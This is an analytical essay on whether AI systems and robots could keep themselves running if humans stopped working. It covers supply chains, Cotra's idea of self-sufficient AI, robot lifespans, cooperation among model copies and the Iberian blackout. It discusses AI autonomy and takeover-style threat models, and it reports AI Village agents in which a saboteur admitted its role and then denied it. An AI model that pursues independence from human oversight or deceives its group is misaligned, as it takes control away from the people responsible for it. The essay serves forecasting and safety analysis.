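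The participant who proposed the simpler industry is probably right that much of today's complexity exists to save money. Factory-grown quartz, for instance, could replace natural quartz but would cost more. Nobody knows how much simpler the whole chain could become, because nobody has designed or tested a minimal version that goes from raw materials to a working server. An AI that tried to build one would also lack the practical know-how, since no engineer has ever run such a factory.

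## Why upkeep calls for many AIs and robots rather than one

Even a simplified chip industry would have to run mines, chemical plants, power stations and server halls at the same time. The dependence claim therefore leads to a conclusion about what kind of AI could ever do without people:

1. An AI's upkeep consists of many different jobs in places far apart.
2. Many of these jobs have to happen at the same time, because the buffers are too short for one worker to do them in turn.
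3. One agent with one body can do only one job in one place at a time.
4. Therefore an AI that keeps itself running without people has to be an AI collective, a group of instances and robots that divide the work.

The main reason for using many machines is timing. A server hall overheats within minutes of losing its cooling, a generator needs a fuel delivery every day or two, and a wafer spends about three months in the fab. A single robot that could do every job might still be at the fuel depot when the cooling pumps failed. The jobs also depend on one another. In his newsletter, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a plan for a lunar industry that would grow over six generations of machines. Its excavators must deliver enough soil every hour to keep the other machines working. The first generation makes gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics and solar cells, and only the sixth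 makes all of its own electronics.

A modern person is in the same position, as noted in the parity reply. But the smallest self-sufficient group is probably very different for humans and AIs. A few hundred foragers with hand tools can feed themselves and raise the next generation. An AI collective needs a supply chain for chips and another for power, and nobody knows how few robots could run them.

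### One model, a million instances

One could object that a million instances of the same model, each operating a robot, are a single agent with a million bodies. Upkeep would still require as many robots, but coordination would be much easier because there would be no separate agents to disagree with each other.

The instances share their weights, but each one works from its own context, the text and sensor readings it has received. An instance in a Chilean mine has no access to what another records in a Taiwanese chip factory unless it gets a message. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, point out that two agents built on a large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind chatbots, are exact copies only if they share the model, its numerical precision, the surrounding software and the instructions. Instances with different jobs would have different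 instructions, so they would not be exact copies. Whether they behave like one agent depends on how well they share information and whether they keep the same goals.

In some kinds of work, one agent with a library of skills can perform nearly as well as a team of specialists while using much less computation, according to *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026). Beyond a certain number of skills, the agent gets worse at choosing the right one, mainly when the skills are similar. One model might therefore learn many of the trades that upkeep requires, but it would still need a body at each place where there was work.

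Using more agents does not always help either. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that groups of agents ranged from 81 per cent better than a single agent, on financial analysis that divides easily into parts, to 70 per cent worse, on planning in which each step depends on the last. Replacing fans in a thousand buildings also divides easily, but scheduling an entire supply chain is more like the planning task, so a collective might do better with a few central planners.

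There could be a great many instances. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early estimate in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog. He assumed that training the first human-level AI, around 2036, would take 10^30 calculations, and that running one copy would take 10^14 a second. The computers that had trained it could then provide

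10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of work

That is about 300 million years, enough to run 300 million copies for a year each. Their number would equal about 6 per cent of the world's 5 billion working-age people. Both inputs were guesses about a system that did not exist, so the result shows only what people thought possible in 2022.

An H100 GPU performs at most about 10^15 calculations a second at the precision common in training, enough to run ten of Karnofsky's copies. Running all the copies would take some 32 million GPUs, which would draw about 22 gigawatts before cooling. At the rate seen in Meta's Llama 3 training job, there would be about 15,000 interruptions a day. Even if each took a robot an hour to fix, 750 robots working 20 hours a day could keep up, provided they were in the right buildings. Replacing the chips and the equipment that powers them would take far more labour.

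### Self-sufficient AI

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (January 2026) proposed a more definite milestone for forecasters than AGI. Self-sufficient AI is a population of AI systems, together with its supporting robots, factories and power stations, that could survive and keep making copies of itself if every human suddenly died.

Her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, describes the work involved. Robots would have to maintain the power supply and the buildings just to keep the AIs running. To grow, the AIs could at first make their software more efficient and fit more copies onto the same hardware. Once those gains ran out, they would have to mine quartz, make chips, and build data centres and power stations. In time they would also need substitutes for scarce materials and protection against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which are caused by the sun and can damage power grids.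 This definition requires more than survival, since a collective that exactly replaced its losses would last without meeting it.

An AI could also be capable of all these jobs and still fail if people had never put it in charge of them. If humans still did the physical work at power stations, for example, the AIs might not be able to build enough robots before the grid failed. Cotra sees this as an advantage of the definition, because forecasters who use it must consider how widely people will use AI as well as how capable it will become. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay the use of AI within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. In January she thought self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

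In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides the path into stages by how much an industry's output would fall without its human workers. Every major industry today would lose 100 per cent of its output. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines alone can produce anything. At "parity", losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the people, and at "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. Chess has already passed this point, because a human partner adds nothing to a good chess program.

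She applies these stages separately to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, fabs, power stations and everything else that AI systems run on. She thinks that research is close to adequacy and might have reached it, but that production would get there only after people had installed AI in enough places and built enough robots. A collective could reach adequacy in production and still not last. A fab that made a few chips without people would meet this definition, but it would eventually stop if nobody could replace its worn-out machines.

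*Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan is 'use AI to make AI safe'*, an interview summary, reports that Cotra expects AI systems to outperform the best experts at any remote computer task in the early 2030s. A collective of these systems could then employ people to do the physical work of building robots.

### Hands, joints and the remaining 1 per cent

Timothy B. Lee, who debated these forecasts with Cotra, gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens. Neither forecast comes from a model of the supply chain. Cotra expects AI to become much more intelligent while companies automate physical and mental work in parallel. Lee reasons from the robots he has covered as a reporter. About six years before the debate, he saw Starship's delivery robots and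 wrote that they would soon be everywhere. The robots worked well and the company has grown a lot, but they are still not everywhere. He suspects that repairs and the cost of human helpers held them back.

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about how much robots are limited by their bodies as well as their software. Cotra thinks humanoid robots are of little use today mostly because the software that controls them isn't good enough. If so, better AI could make existing bodies useful quite suddenly. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack even the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels, so they cannot train an AI on that information. Others reply that robots could use different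 sensors, as driverless cars use laser scanners to make up for what their cameras miss.

Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. His main concern is the combination of cost, battery life and repairs. He contrasts the human body, which works for decades, with a million-dollar prototype that runs for an hour or two and breaks after a few days. A cut finger also heals, and he knows of no way to make a steel or plastic hand that does.

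The number of robots could grow quickly if production doubled every year, as Cotra asks Lee to imagine. If factories made 10,000 humanoid robots in the first year, they would have made more than a million in total by the end of the seventh year and more than 100 million by the end of the fourteenth. Lee accepts that such trends are predictable once they begin, but doubts that this one has begun, because a robot that returns to the factory every week isn't worth buying.

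### When robots can replace themselves

How long a robot lasts also decides whether a robot population could continue without people. Suppose a robot works h hours a day and lasts T days, and that replacing it takes C hours of labour. C has to include mining, making the parts, and the robot's share of the labour that supplies the AIs with chips and power. The population can last only if

h × T > C

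Otherwise the robots wear out faster than they can build replacements. The table assumes that each robot works 20 hours a day and that C is 5,000 hours, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Robot | Labour in its lifetime | Share needed for its replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Lasts one week | 140 hours | 36 times what it has |
| Lasts 250 days | 5,000 hours | All of it |
| Lasts five years | 36,500 hours | About 14 per cent |
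| Lasts five years but works at a tenth of the speed | Equal to 3,650 hours | 137 per cent |

The population whose robots last a week dies out, while the one whose robots last five years has most of its labour left for growth or other work. Human populations have met a similar condition. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years provides 80,000 hours of labour, and part of it goes into raising children.

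Speed can matter as much as durability. In a comment on Neyer's *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"* (2022), an essay on LessWrong, Donald Hobson wrote that self-replicating robots could take ten times as long as humans and it wouldn't matter, so long as they were reliable. The last row of the table is a counterexample. Slowness is harmless only if the robots last long enough, or take few enough resources to build, to make up for it.

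The condition does not depend on the number of robots. A thousand robots that each last a week can do 140,000 hours of labour in total, but replacing them takes 5 million. Lee suggests that if an AI needed only a thousand bodies, it could manage with robots that broke down every week by constantly repairing or replacing them. That would work if the repairs were small. If a robot needed a new elbow motor each week, and the motor took five hours of labour to make and fit, the robot would still have 135 of its 140 hours left for other work and could go on for years. If it needed complete replacement every week, somebody else would have to provide the labour.

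Nobody has measured C, but prices give a very rough idea of part of it. If a robot costs $100,000 and all of that money eventually pays for labour at $20 an hour, the robot takes 5,000 hours of labour to make. High profits along the supply chain would lower the number of hours, and low wages would raise it. Some small Chinese humanoids sell for under $20,000, or less than 1,000 hours by the same method. But these prices depend on a world economy that mass-produces motors and chips for millions of other customers, and they leave out the robot's share of the AIs' data centres.

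The evidence on durability is much better for robots that stay in one place. Factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots in operation at the end of 2024, mostly arms fixed to the floor, and these commonly work for ten years or more. Humanoids are far scarcer, with estimates of 2025 shipments ranging from about 13,000 to 18,000, and most are too new for anyone to know how long they will last. The American company Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoids had run for more than 1,250 hours over about 11 months at a BMW factory, and that the forearm failed most often. Even if a single robot had done all this work, it would have provided only a quarter of the 5,000 hours. Figure then replaced the model with a newer one, so the trial did not establish its maximum lifespan.

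Cotra also considers an alternative to robots of this kind. AI systems far more intelligent than people might direct laboratory work to create tiny, partly biological machines that could copy themselves from common elements. If these machines reproduced within hours, as bacteria do, C would be so small that the condition would hardly matter. Nobody has built such a machine, and Lee thinks it might take decades but does not rule it out.

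### How many people would still be needed

Before robots could do everything, an AI collective might depend on a fairly small number of human workers. Cotra describes people with no special training wearing cameras and earpieces and following an AI's instructions. Lee agrees that this could become possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, though he hopes people would refuse.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people AI systems would still need. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's systems going, and Lee doesn't dispute it. She finds it plausible that millions of robots could one day do nearly all the work with the help of only thousands of people. Lee thinks it would take many more. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest, because a machine that can do the last 1 per cent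 costs too much. He also points out that the remaining work is spread over the whole world, so a mine in Chile that only occasionally needs a person's help still needs someone in Chile.

Spreading work over many sites can raise the number of people a collective needs, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose 30 million people do the work today and robots take over 99 per cent of it, leaving enough work for 300,000 people. Suppose also that the work is spread over 200,000 mines, substations, factories and cable routes, and that each site needs somebody on call day and night, which takes about four people. The collective would then need 800,000 people, though most would be idle most of the time. Automating 99.9 per cent of the work would leave a tenth as much for people to do, but the number on call would fall only if some sites needed nobody.

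This number should therefore fall more slowly than the share of human labour, and then drop sharply if general-purpose robots become good enough to stay at the sites. Lee would see a rapid increase in cheap, durable humanoids as a sign that he was wrong. Cotra wants someone to map the whole production chain, count how many people it needs, and track that number over time.

### Twenty-one technologies

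Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, had tried to list what AI would need two years earlier. Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, names 21 "self-sustaining technologies" in five groups:

- Seven concern hardware: self-repair, self-diagnosis, manufacturing and timely replacement, spare parts, robustness and security, physical protection, and self-replication.
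- Three concern resources: a lasting energy supply, efficient use of energy, and the ability to acquire materials.
- Two concern perception: recognising objects and events, and advanced sensors.
- Four are ways to learn and adapt, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system improves through rewards and penalties.
- Five concern relations with others: communication links, communication between agents, judgement by human ethics, judgement by the ethics of an AI society, and the ability to develop ethical rules.

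The last group reflects an assumption that, without people, a society of several AIs would handle the upkeep of AI. Yamakawa built this assumption into his questions and did not test it.

Yamakawa asked versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, in five runs, to rate how hard each technology would be to achieve, from 1 (months to a few years) to 5 (possibly more than a century). The ratings covered four situations: with people on hand, with people helping from a distance, with no people on Earth, and with no people in space. In four of the runs, difficulty rose as human help decreased. In two of these four, the models rated many of the technologies as a century or more away for an AI alone on Earth. In the other two, they estimated several decades to a century for everything except self-replication and the ethical abilities. Yamakawa concludes that complete independence would probably take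 more than 100 years at the current level of technology, but that human help could shorten this considerably.

The ratings are weak evidence for any particular date. A language model that gives a difficulty of 4.5 produces an answer that resembles what people have written on the subject, including science fiction and other guesses, without testing a robot or examining a supply chain. Agreement among the runs adds little evidence, because the models were trained on much of the same text. The list also came largely from conversations with ChatGPT, so any technology that did not come up in them could be missing from the ratings.

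The fifth run, which again used Gemini, gives another reason for doubt because it reversed the order, rating every technology easiest to achieve in space without people. Most got a rating of 2.5 there, which would mean a few decades at most. Yamakawa suggests why this might be true, citing reasons such as plentiful sunlight and the absence of regulations. But the same method produced two contradictory results, and an explanation found afterwards can't show which is right. Yamakawa warns against trusting the predictions too much, though he adds that human forecasts often lack clear logic too. The list is still useful as a set of questions to ask about a proposed collective.

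### Would copies trust one another?

Mark Neyer, the former Google engineer who proposed the sealed data centre as a warning sign, doubts that making copies would solve an AI's upkeep problem. He compares copying to cell division, which creates a new organism that might compete with the first. If copies in two data centres disagree, each may conclude that the other has a fault, and they have no obvious way to settle which is right. The original could build an off switch into the copy, but this would help only if the original never developed a fault. Neyer concludes that an AI would be safest if it supported all the complex agents around it, including people.

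Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that he might not fully trust copies of himself but would trust them far more than the rest of the world. Hobson found a contradiction in the essay: the AI cooperates with humans, who have completely different goals, but is too afraid of an exact copy of itself to make one. Neyer's position is slightly less inconsistent than that. Humans supply electricity and parts, whereas a copy in the same data centre uses the same GPUs, as another commenter, Aaro Salosensaari, pointed out. Cooperating with humans can therefore be safer for the AI than making a copy, but only while it needs the humans and the copies have to compete for hardware.

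Hobson suggests that three AIs could take a majority vote. If each copy is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two of the three are wrong at once is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or 0.03 per cent. If the error comes from a flaw in the weights they share, all three give the same wrong answer and the vote achieves nothing. This is a common-cause failure of judgement. A vote works better against damage to one copy, and a checksum can also reveal whether its weights have changed. Neither can tell whether a copy with intact weights has come to pursue a different goal because of what it has experienced. Salosensaari proposes making a limited helper that can prove its goals are still compatible, but notes that this resembles the alignment problem, the unsolved problem of ensuring that an AI does what its makers want.

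Experiments with today's models show that AIs with identical weights do not always cooperate. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten agents running the same model tasks that required pieces of information held by the others. They instructed every agent to maximise the group's total revenue, and agents could send a piece without penalty and still keep it. An ideal group could complete about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Groups of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79 per cent of that and groups of OpenAI's o3-mini 50 per cent, but groups of o3, a more capable model, reached only 17 per cent.

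To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95 per cent of the ideal. When software made the requests and the agents only had to decide whether to answer, o3 reached 15 per cent. The agents could do the work but often failed to share. The test may exaggerate this problem for some models. When o3-mini's agents made their own requests, they answered 95 per cent of them. Its score fell from 50 to 17 per cent when software made the requests instead, so the number of requests may have overwhelmed the agents.

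A small bonus for sharing helped the models that withheld information, and explicit instructions roughly doubled the performance of those that handled the task badly. The study tested eight models from 2025. Newer ones may cooperate better, although the more capable models in the study did not reliably do so.

Telling a model that its partner is a copy of itself can help the two coordinate. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found that models told this became better at choosing the same answer as their partner. Kundu and colleagues tested nine models on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. When told how similar the other player was, six models switched from constant betrayal to full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent similarity. GPT-5.4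 mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent similarity and not at all at 100. Some models also responded to similarity scores that were random noise.

Kundu and colleagues also prove a result about players who reason in this way. Let b be the chance that another player would change strategy along with you, n the number of players, and R the gap between a player's best and worst possible results. In equilibrium, each player falls short of the best strategy they could all share by at most

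R × (1 − b^(n−1))

Exact copies have b = 1, so they lose nothing. With b = 0.99, the limit on the loss is 1 per cent of R for two players, nearly 10 per cent for 11, and almost 100 per cent for 1,000. The theorem therefore gives near-copies in a large collective almost no guarantee. They might still cooperate, especially if they share one goal, because the dilemma exists only when each player has a separate payoff.

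Information about identity can also make cooperation worse. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had pairs of models choose how many of 10 points to put into a common pool each round. When told, falsely, that they were playing against themselves, all four models gave less on average if the instructions favoured the common good, and 2 to 3 points more, by the study's figures, if the instructions favoured selfishness. With reworded instructions, most of these differences shrank to less than a point and some changed direction. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, mixed models from up to five families in groups of 9 to 25. When the agents could see each other's family, they split into factions, and their success rate in cooperative tasks fell from 96 to 81 per cent. Hiding the labels prevented this.

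Larger groups also spend more effort on coordination. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites an analysis of seven systems on more than 200 tasks, in which teams of agents often did little better than one agent. About 42 per cent of the teams' failures came from poor design, such as unclear roles, and 37 per cent from breakdowns between agents, such as lost information or conflicting assumptions. Better organisation might therefore prevent many of these failures.

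AI Village, a long-running project in which 27 agents from different developers share tasks and a group chat, gives some idea of how such groups behave over weeks. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how the agents summarise their memories to save space and leave out the doubts they had recorded. In one case they imagined a document, searched for it for a day, and treated it as gaslighting when humans told them it did not exist. In a game with secret saboteurs, one agent mistook another's badly indented code for a hidden message, and the group voted out the agent that wrote it. In the same game, a saboteur admitted its role in the chat and then denied having done so, which led the others to doubt their own records.

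The Village is not a controlled experiment, and office projects differ from repairing machines. The agents often had no clear sign of whether they had finished a task, whereas it is easy to check whether a repaired pump moves water. But some hardware faults are silent, such as the miscalculating GPU that took ByteDance more than eight hours of testing to find. A collective that agreed on a false diagnosis could keep replacing the wrong part, and without people involved, no one outside the group could correct it.

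## What happens to people and to AIs if outside support stops

We can compare how people and AIs would fare in two scenarios, one in which all human work stops but the machines remain, and another in which industry stops but the people remain. Neither has happened worldwide, but mainland Spain and Portugal lost their whole electricity supply for most of a day on 28 April 2025, which gives some idea of how the first hours of either might go.

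### Sixteen hours without a grid

The Iberian grid collapsed in 27 seconds. The collapse began at 12:32:57, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Over the next 20 seconds, three groups of wind and solar plants that had been producing about 2,000 megawatts disconnected, mainly in south-west Spain. Generators normally help to hold the voltage down, so each disconnection raised it, and the overvoltage caused more plants to disconnect. At 12:33:21 Spain lost its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco. The whole system was down three seconds later, according to the preliminary timeline that ENTSO-E (2025) published in May.

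When the frequency fell, the automatic defences cut off customers as designed, which is the right response to a shortage of power. But the main problem was excess voltage, and cutting off customers does not lower it. Spain had shunt reactors, which lower voltage, but staff had to connect them by hand. About 58 per cent of their capacity was in use at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest.

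*Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery* (Beck Peccoz, 2025), a talk from ESpanix, lists what stopped and when. ESpanix runs internet exchanges, the sites where networks pass traffic to one another.

| Service | How long it lasted |
|---|---|
| Trains, lifts, traffic lights, card payments | Stopped at once |
| Local telecoms equipment without batteries | Stopped at once |
| Mobile data | About 2 hours |
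| Mobile calls | About 4 hours |
| Small data centres | Went down over the following hours |
| Large data centres | Kept running, with one exception |
| Hospitals, airports, water supply, national broadcasters | Kept running |

GSMA's *From Vulnerability to Resilience* describes how mobile operators in Portugal had to save energy aggressively as demand surged and their backup power ran down. Hohlfeld's *When the Lights Went Out* reports that traffic at four large internet exchanges fell by 33 to 70 per cent within minutes but never stopped. Hours later, the diesel generators at one major data centre began to fail, and parts of the building lost power. This disrupted internet routing worldwide more than the national blackout had.

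Fuel was the main difficulty for sites on backup power. Petrol stations were out of service, and tankers could not refill because of huge traffic jams. At a small data centre in Madrid, staff drained fuel from their own cars to run the only generator, and they had 20 minutes of fuel left when the grid came back. Police escorted a water company's tanker through the traffic. ESpanix had a satellite phone for emergencies, but it was useless because no other phone worked.

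The usual industry standard requires data centres to store 12 hours of fuel. Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPARC* that the Spanish grid took 16 hours to return, so a site with only the required fuel and no delivery would have had no power for the last four.

Restarting a dead grid is slow because a large power station needs electricity for its own pumps, fans and controls before it can generate any. A few stations can start from their own batteries or small generators, which is called a black start. Operators connect such a station to a limited number of customers, keep supply and demand equal within this island, enlarge it step by step and then join it to other islands.

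Spain also had help from its neighbours. The grid operator Red Eléctrica (2025) says the connection with France energised the first substation at 12:43. The line from Morocco followed at 13:04, and by 15:30 eight black-start islands were working in Spain, according to Power Peak Digest. In Portugal the first attempts at a black start failed, and the two plants succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26. Portugal had its transmission grid back at 00:22 and Spain at about 04:00. By 07:00 Red Eléctrica had restored 99.95 per cent of demand.

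Europe had not had such a severe blackout for more than 20 years. One 16-hour outage in 20 years would leave the power on for over 99.99 per cent of the time, but only because people restart the system. If nobody did, the power would stay off after the first such failure.

### If the workers disappear and the machines stay

No one has tested how long a national grid would run unattended, so any estimate has to come from how its parts work. Automatic controls would keep many power stations running at first. Coal stations would probably be among the first to stop, because the bunkers beside their boilers usually hold about a day's supply or less, and workers have to refill them from the coal yard. Gas-fired stations get their fuel from pipelines and could run for longer. A nuclear reactor holds more than a year's fuel, but its safety systems shut it down when the grid becomes unstable, and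 operators have to restart it. Hydroelectric plants, many of which already run without staff on site, might last the longest.

Without people, offices and factories would also use much less power, and lightly loaded lines push the voltage up. ENTSO-E lists light loading among the causes of the Iberian collapse. An unattended Spanish grid could fail in much the same way, because nobody would connect the shunt reactors that lower the voltage. Other common dangers, such as storms and tripped generators, would continue with no one to respond to them. A widespread collapse within hours or days is therefore much more likely than one that takes months, although a few isolated areas with their own hydroelectric plants might keep their power for longer.

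Data centres would then switch to their generators, and most would lose power within about three days. A few would stop sooner because of faulty generators, as happened in Spain. A site with its own dam or solar farm could keep running, but it would slowly lose servers to faults that software cannot fix, and the first serious cooling failure would shut it down.

After some months, the fuel left in the generators would start to deteriorate, and trees would grow into the power lines. In August 2003, even with a full workforce, untrimmed trees in Ohio touched several lines while a control room's alarm software was not working, causing a blackout that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Without workers to maintain it, a grid that had survived the first week would be less likely to survive the first summer.

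Much of the equipment would sit idle but stay usable for years. Solar panels lose only about half a per cent of their output a year. Their inverters, which convert the panels' current for the grid, commonly last 10 to 15 years, but most switch off when the grid is down. Disks and tapes would still hold the weights of many models. An AI could use this equipment only if at least one instance still had power and could control a robot.

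### One chip, a solar panel and two robots

In the forum discussion of Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1*, two participants disagree about whether an AI could rebuild from what humans left behind. One imagines that all humans die at the same moment, leaving one AI as capable as John von Neumann. It runs on a single solar-powered chip and controls two robots remotely. The robots can build more robots from scrap, and whenever they find another chip and solar panel, they can start another copy of the AI. The other participant answers that solar-powered chips and robots depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months.

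The proposer and the critic make different assumptions about maintenance and spare parts. The proposer says that solar cells work for 30 years and that GPUs reportedly last for decades, especially if the AI keeps them cool and free of dust. Houses on any street contain decent GPUs, and the proposer thinks data centres hold hundreds of millions more. The proposer also says that if one robot breaks, another can repair it. The critic thinks that machines need constant human maintenance and that, after a collapse, the AI would have far less computing power and fewer resources within easy reach.

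The proposer also assumes the AI has as much time as it needs, and grants that it would take a long time to run a chip industry alone. The critic at first estimates that AIs would need 300 to 3,000 years or more before they could keep producing robots, unless they had already automated the economy, but gives no calculation. As for skill, the proposer points to clumsy, fingerless robots that students built for about $20,000, which can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal under remote control. The critic doubts that the first AI with such abilities would need so little hardware.

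Much of the disagreement was a misunderstanding. Once it was clear that the AI did not draw its power from the grid, the critic agreed that the AI could rebuild, though slowly. The proposer accepted that powering a chip from a solar panel takes some work, because many home solar systems shut down when the grid does, but argued that a resourceful engineer could get round this with car batteries and wires. The proposer used the scenario in which all humans suddenly die only to find out where the two disagreed, and did not claim it was realistic.

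They left open how much hardware the AI would need, which determines how many solar panels it needs. A 400-watt panel produces perhaps 70 watts on average over day and night, so a 700-watt GPU like those that trained Llama 3 needs about ten panels, plus batteries for the night. The eight GPUs that run a compressed copy of the largest Llama 3 model need about 80 panels. An ordinary town may have that many, but the robots would have to collect and wire them before the first machine lost power. We can only guess whether future software will ever let a far more capable AI fit on one chip.

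The number of robots at the start matters as well. Suppose each robot has a 60 per cent chance of building two others before it breaks for good, and a 40 per cent chance of building none. On average each robot produces 1.2 successors, so the population tends to grow. It can still die out early through bad luck. If q is the probability that one robot's line of successors eventually ends, then

q = 0.4 + 0.6 × q²

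because the line ends if the robot builds nothing, or if it builds two robots and both of their lines end. The solution that applies here is q = 2/3. Two robots that fail independently therefore have a (2/3)² or 44 per cent chance of leaving no lasting population. For 20 robots the chance is only 0.03 per cent. The proposer does expect a real AI to have many robots in different places, and these invented figures show why that would help far more than having one especially good robot.

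The supply of salvaged chips would also run out. Suppose 100 million GPUs remain and the number still working falls as e^(−0.09t), with t in years, which is the pessimistic reading of Meta's failure record. The stock would shrink to 1,000 in ln(100,000)/0.09 years, or about 128 years. If ageing chips failed at a rate of 0.3 a year instead, it would take about 38 years. Chips that the AI kept switched off in a dry room might last much longer. But if restarting industry took 300 years, the AI would run out of working chips first at either rate. The critic's concession that the AI could rebuild slowly therefore holds only if rebuilding takes decades.

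### If industry stops and the people remain

In the second scenario, people lose electricity, fuel and manufactured goods but can still work. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much food the world could then grow. It considers four causes: nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, a solar storm, coordinated cyberattacks, and a pandemic so deadly that people stay away from critical jobs and the grid collapses for lack of maintenance. The fourth cause links the two scenarios, since an absence of workers can itself stop industry.

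The study covers corn, rice, soybeans and wheat, which provide 57 per cent of the calories in the human diet. Moersdorf and colleagues divided the world's cropland into squares about 9 kilometres across at the equator and fitted a statistical model to the yield of each crop:

ln(expected yield) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

The x values stand for nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, and the local climate and soil. Because the formula gives the logarithm of the yield, a change in any input multiplies the yield by some factor instead of adding a fixed amount. The team fitted the model on 80 per cent of the data, checked it on the rest, and then replaced today's inputs with the ones farmers would have after a collapse.

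In the first year, farmers could draw on existing stocks. The world has about 147 million tonnes of diesel above ground and farms use 111 million tonnes of oil products a year, so tractors could run for about 16 months if nobody else took the diesel. Leftover nitrogen fertiliser would cover about 12 per cent of a normal year's use. Irrigation that needs powered pumps would stop at once. People would slaughter most of their livestock and keep about one head of cattle for every five hectares, mainly to pull ploughs. From the second year on, the fuel, fertiliser and pesticides would be gone, and manure from these cattle would be the only nitrogen farmers could add.

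| Crop | Loss of yield in the first year | Loss once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

Soybeans do well at first because they take nitrogen from the air, but their yield depends heavily on machinery. Losses are greatest where farming is most industrial. North America and Oceania lose almost 48 per cent in the second phase, and parts of Central Europe up to 75 per cent. Africa loses about 26 per cent, with little change between the phases, because many farmers there already use few industrial inputs.

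These estimates are probably too low, because Moersdorf and colleagues lacked the data to include seeds and farmers' skills. Most corn grows from hybrid seed that companies produce for a single season, and many farmers have never worked without machines. An earlier study, which assumed that yields would fall to their preindustrial level, put the loss at about 60 per cent. Moersdorf and colleagues' model also fits poorly where yields are already low. It predicts that rice would yield over 10 per cent more without pesticides, a result they suspect comes from mismatched data.

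Food also has to reach people, and the study assumes that some transport still works. World food reserves normally last four to seven months, and countries that fear shortages may ban exports. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* finds that the fall in yields would cut most countries' food imports by 25 to 50 per cent. Local harvests would fall too, so a country that farms industrially and imports much of its food would be in serious trouble within the first year.

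### Mass death and extinction

Losing half the world's harvest could kill very many people, perhaps billions. Moersdorf and colleagues model harvests but don't estimate deaths, which would depend on how people shared the food, on disease and on war. Humans would go extinct only if no viable group survived anywhere, and the modelled crop losses fall far short of that. Even if every region lost 75 per cent of its harvest, as the worst-hit ones might, the remaining quarter could feed about 2 billion people their present diet. It could feed more if people ate the corn and soybeans that now feed animals.

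If 99.9 per cent of people died, about 8 million would be left. That is within the range of common estimates for the world's population before farming, when people lived by hunting and gathering, without any industry. If the survivors' numbers grew by 1 per cent a year, the population would return to its former size in about 700 years. Growth before modern times was usually much slower, so several thousand years may be more realistic.

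The survivors could also be worse off than early foragers. Few of them would know how to live from the land, wild game would be scarcer in many places, and small scattered groups can die out one by one. The crop study assumes that nobody is trying to kill the survivors, and an attack would make survival less likely. But if people lost only industry, they would still have land, seeds, animals and their own labor, which are enough to produce more food and raise more children.

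### Five kinds of dependence compared

The table compares people and AIs. The collective is hypothetical, and its row assumes capable robots that still rely on salvaged chips.

| | Buffer time | Self-repair | Spare capacity | Ability to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Days without water, one to two months without food | Heals wounds and renews many tissues | Fat, a second kidney | None after death |
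| A human population | Months on stored food, then no fixed limit on smaller harvests | People feed and treat one another | Large, because most people can learn most essential jobs | Can regrow from a small group over centuries or longer |
| One server | None without backup power | Corrects some memory errors | Spare memory rows, sometimes a second power supply | Needs a repairer, though its model can restart elsewhere |
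| A data centre | About half a day to three days without the grid | Software restarts jobs but cannot replace parts | Standby servers and generators | Needs people, new parts and a working grid |
| An AI collective | Days if it needs the grid, perhaps decades with its own power | Robots repair one another | Many copies of the model, and salvaged parts | Only if it restarts chipmaking before the chips run out |

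The fairest comparison is between a human population and today's data centres with the industry behind them, since both are whole systems. Both depend on complex supply chains. When those chains break, farming loses about half its output and the data centres lose all of theirs. Farming is less fragile, as well as less complex, because it can fall back on simpler methods. A farmer without fuel for a tractor can use an ox or, failing that, a spade. With each step down, farms produce less food and more people die, but some production continues. Simpler chips exist too, but making them still requires factories with pure silicon and steady electricity. Restarting a model on another server would not help, because every server would lose its human support at once.

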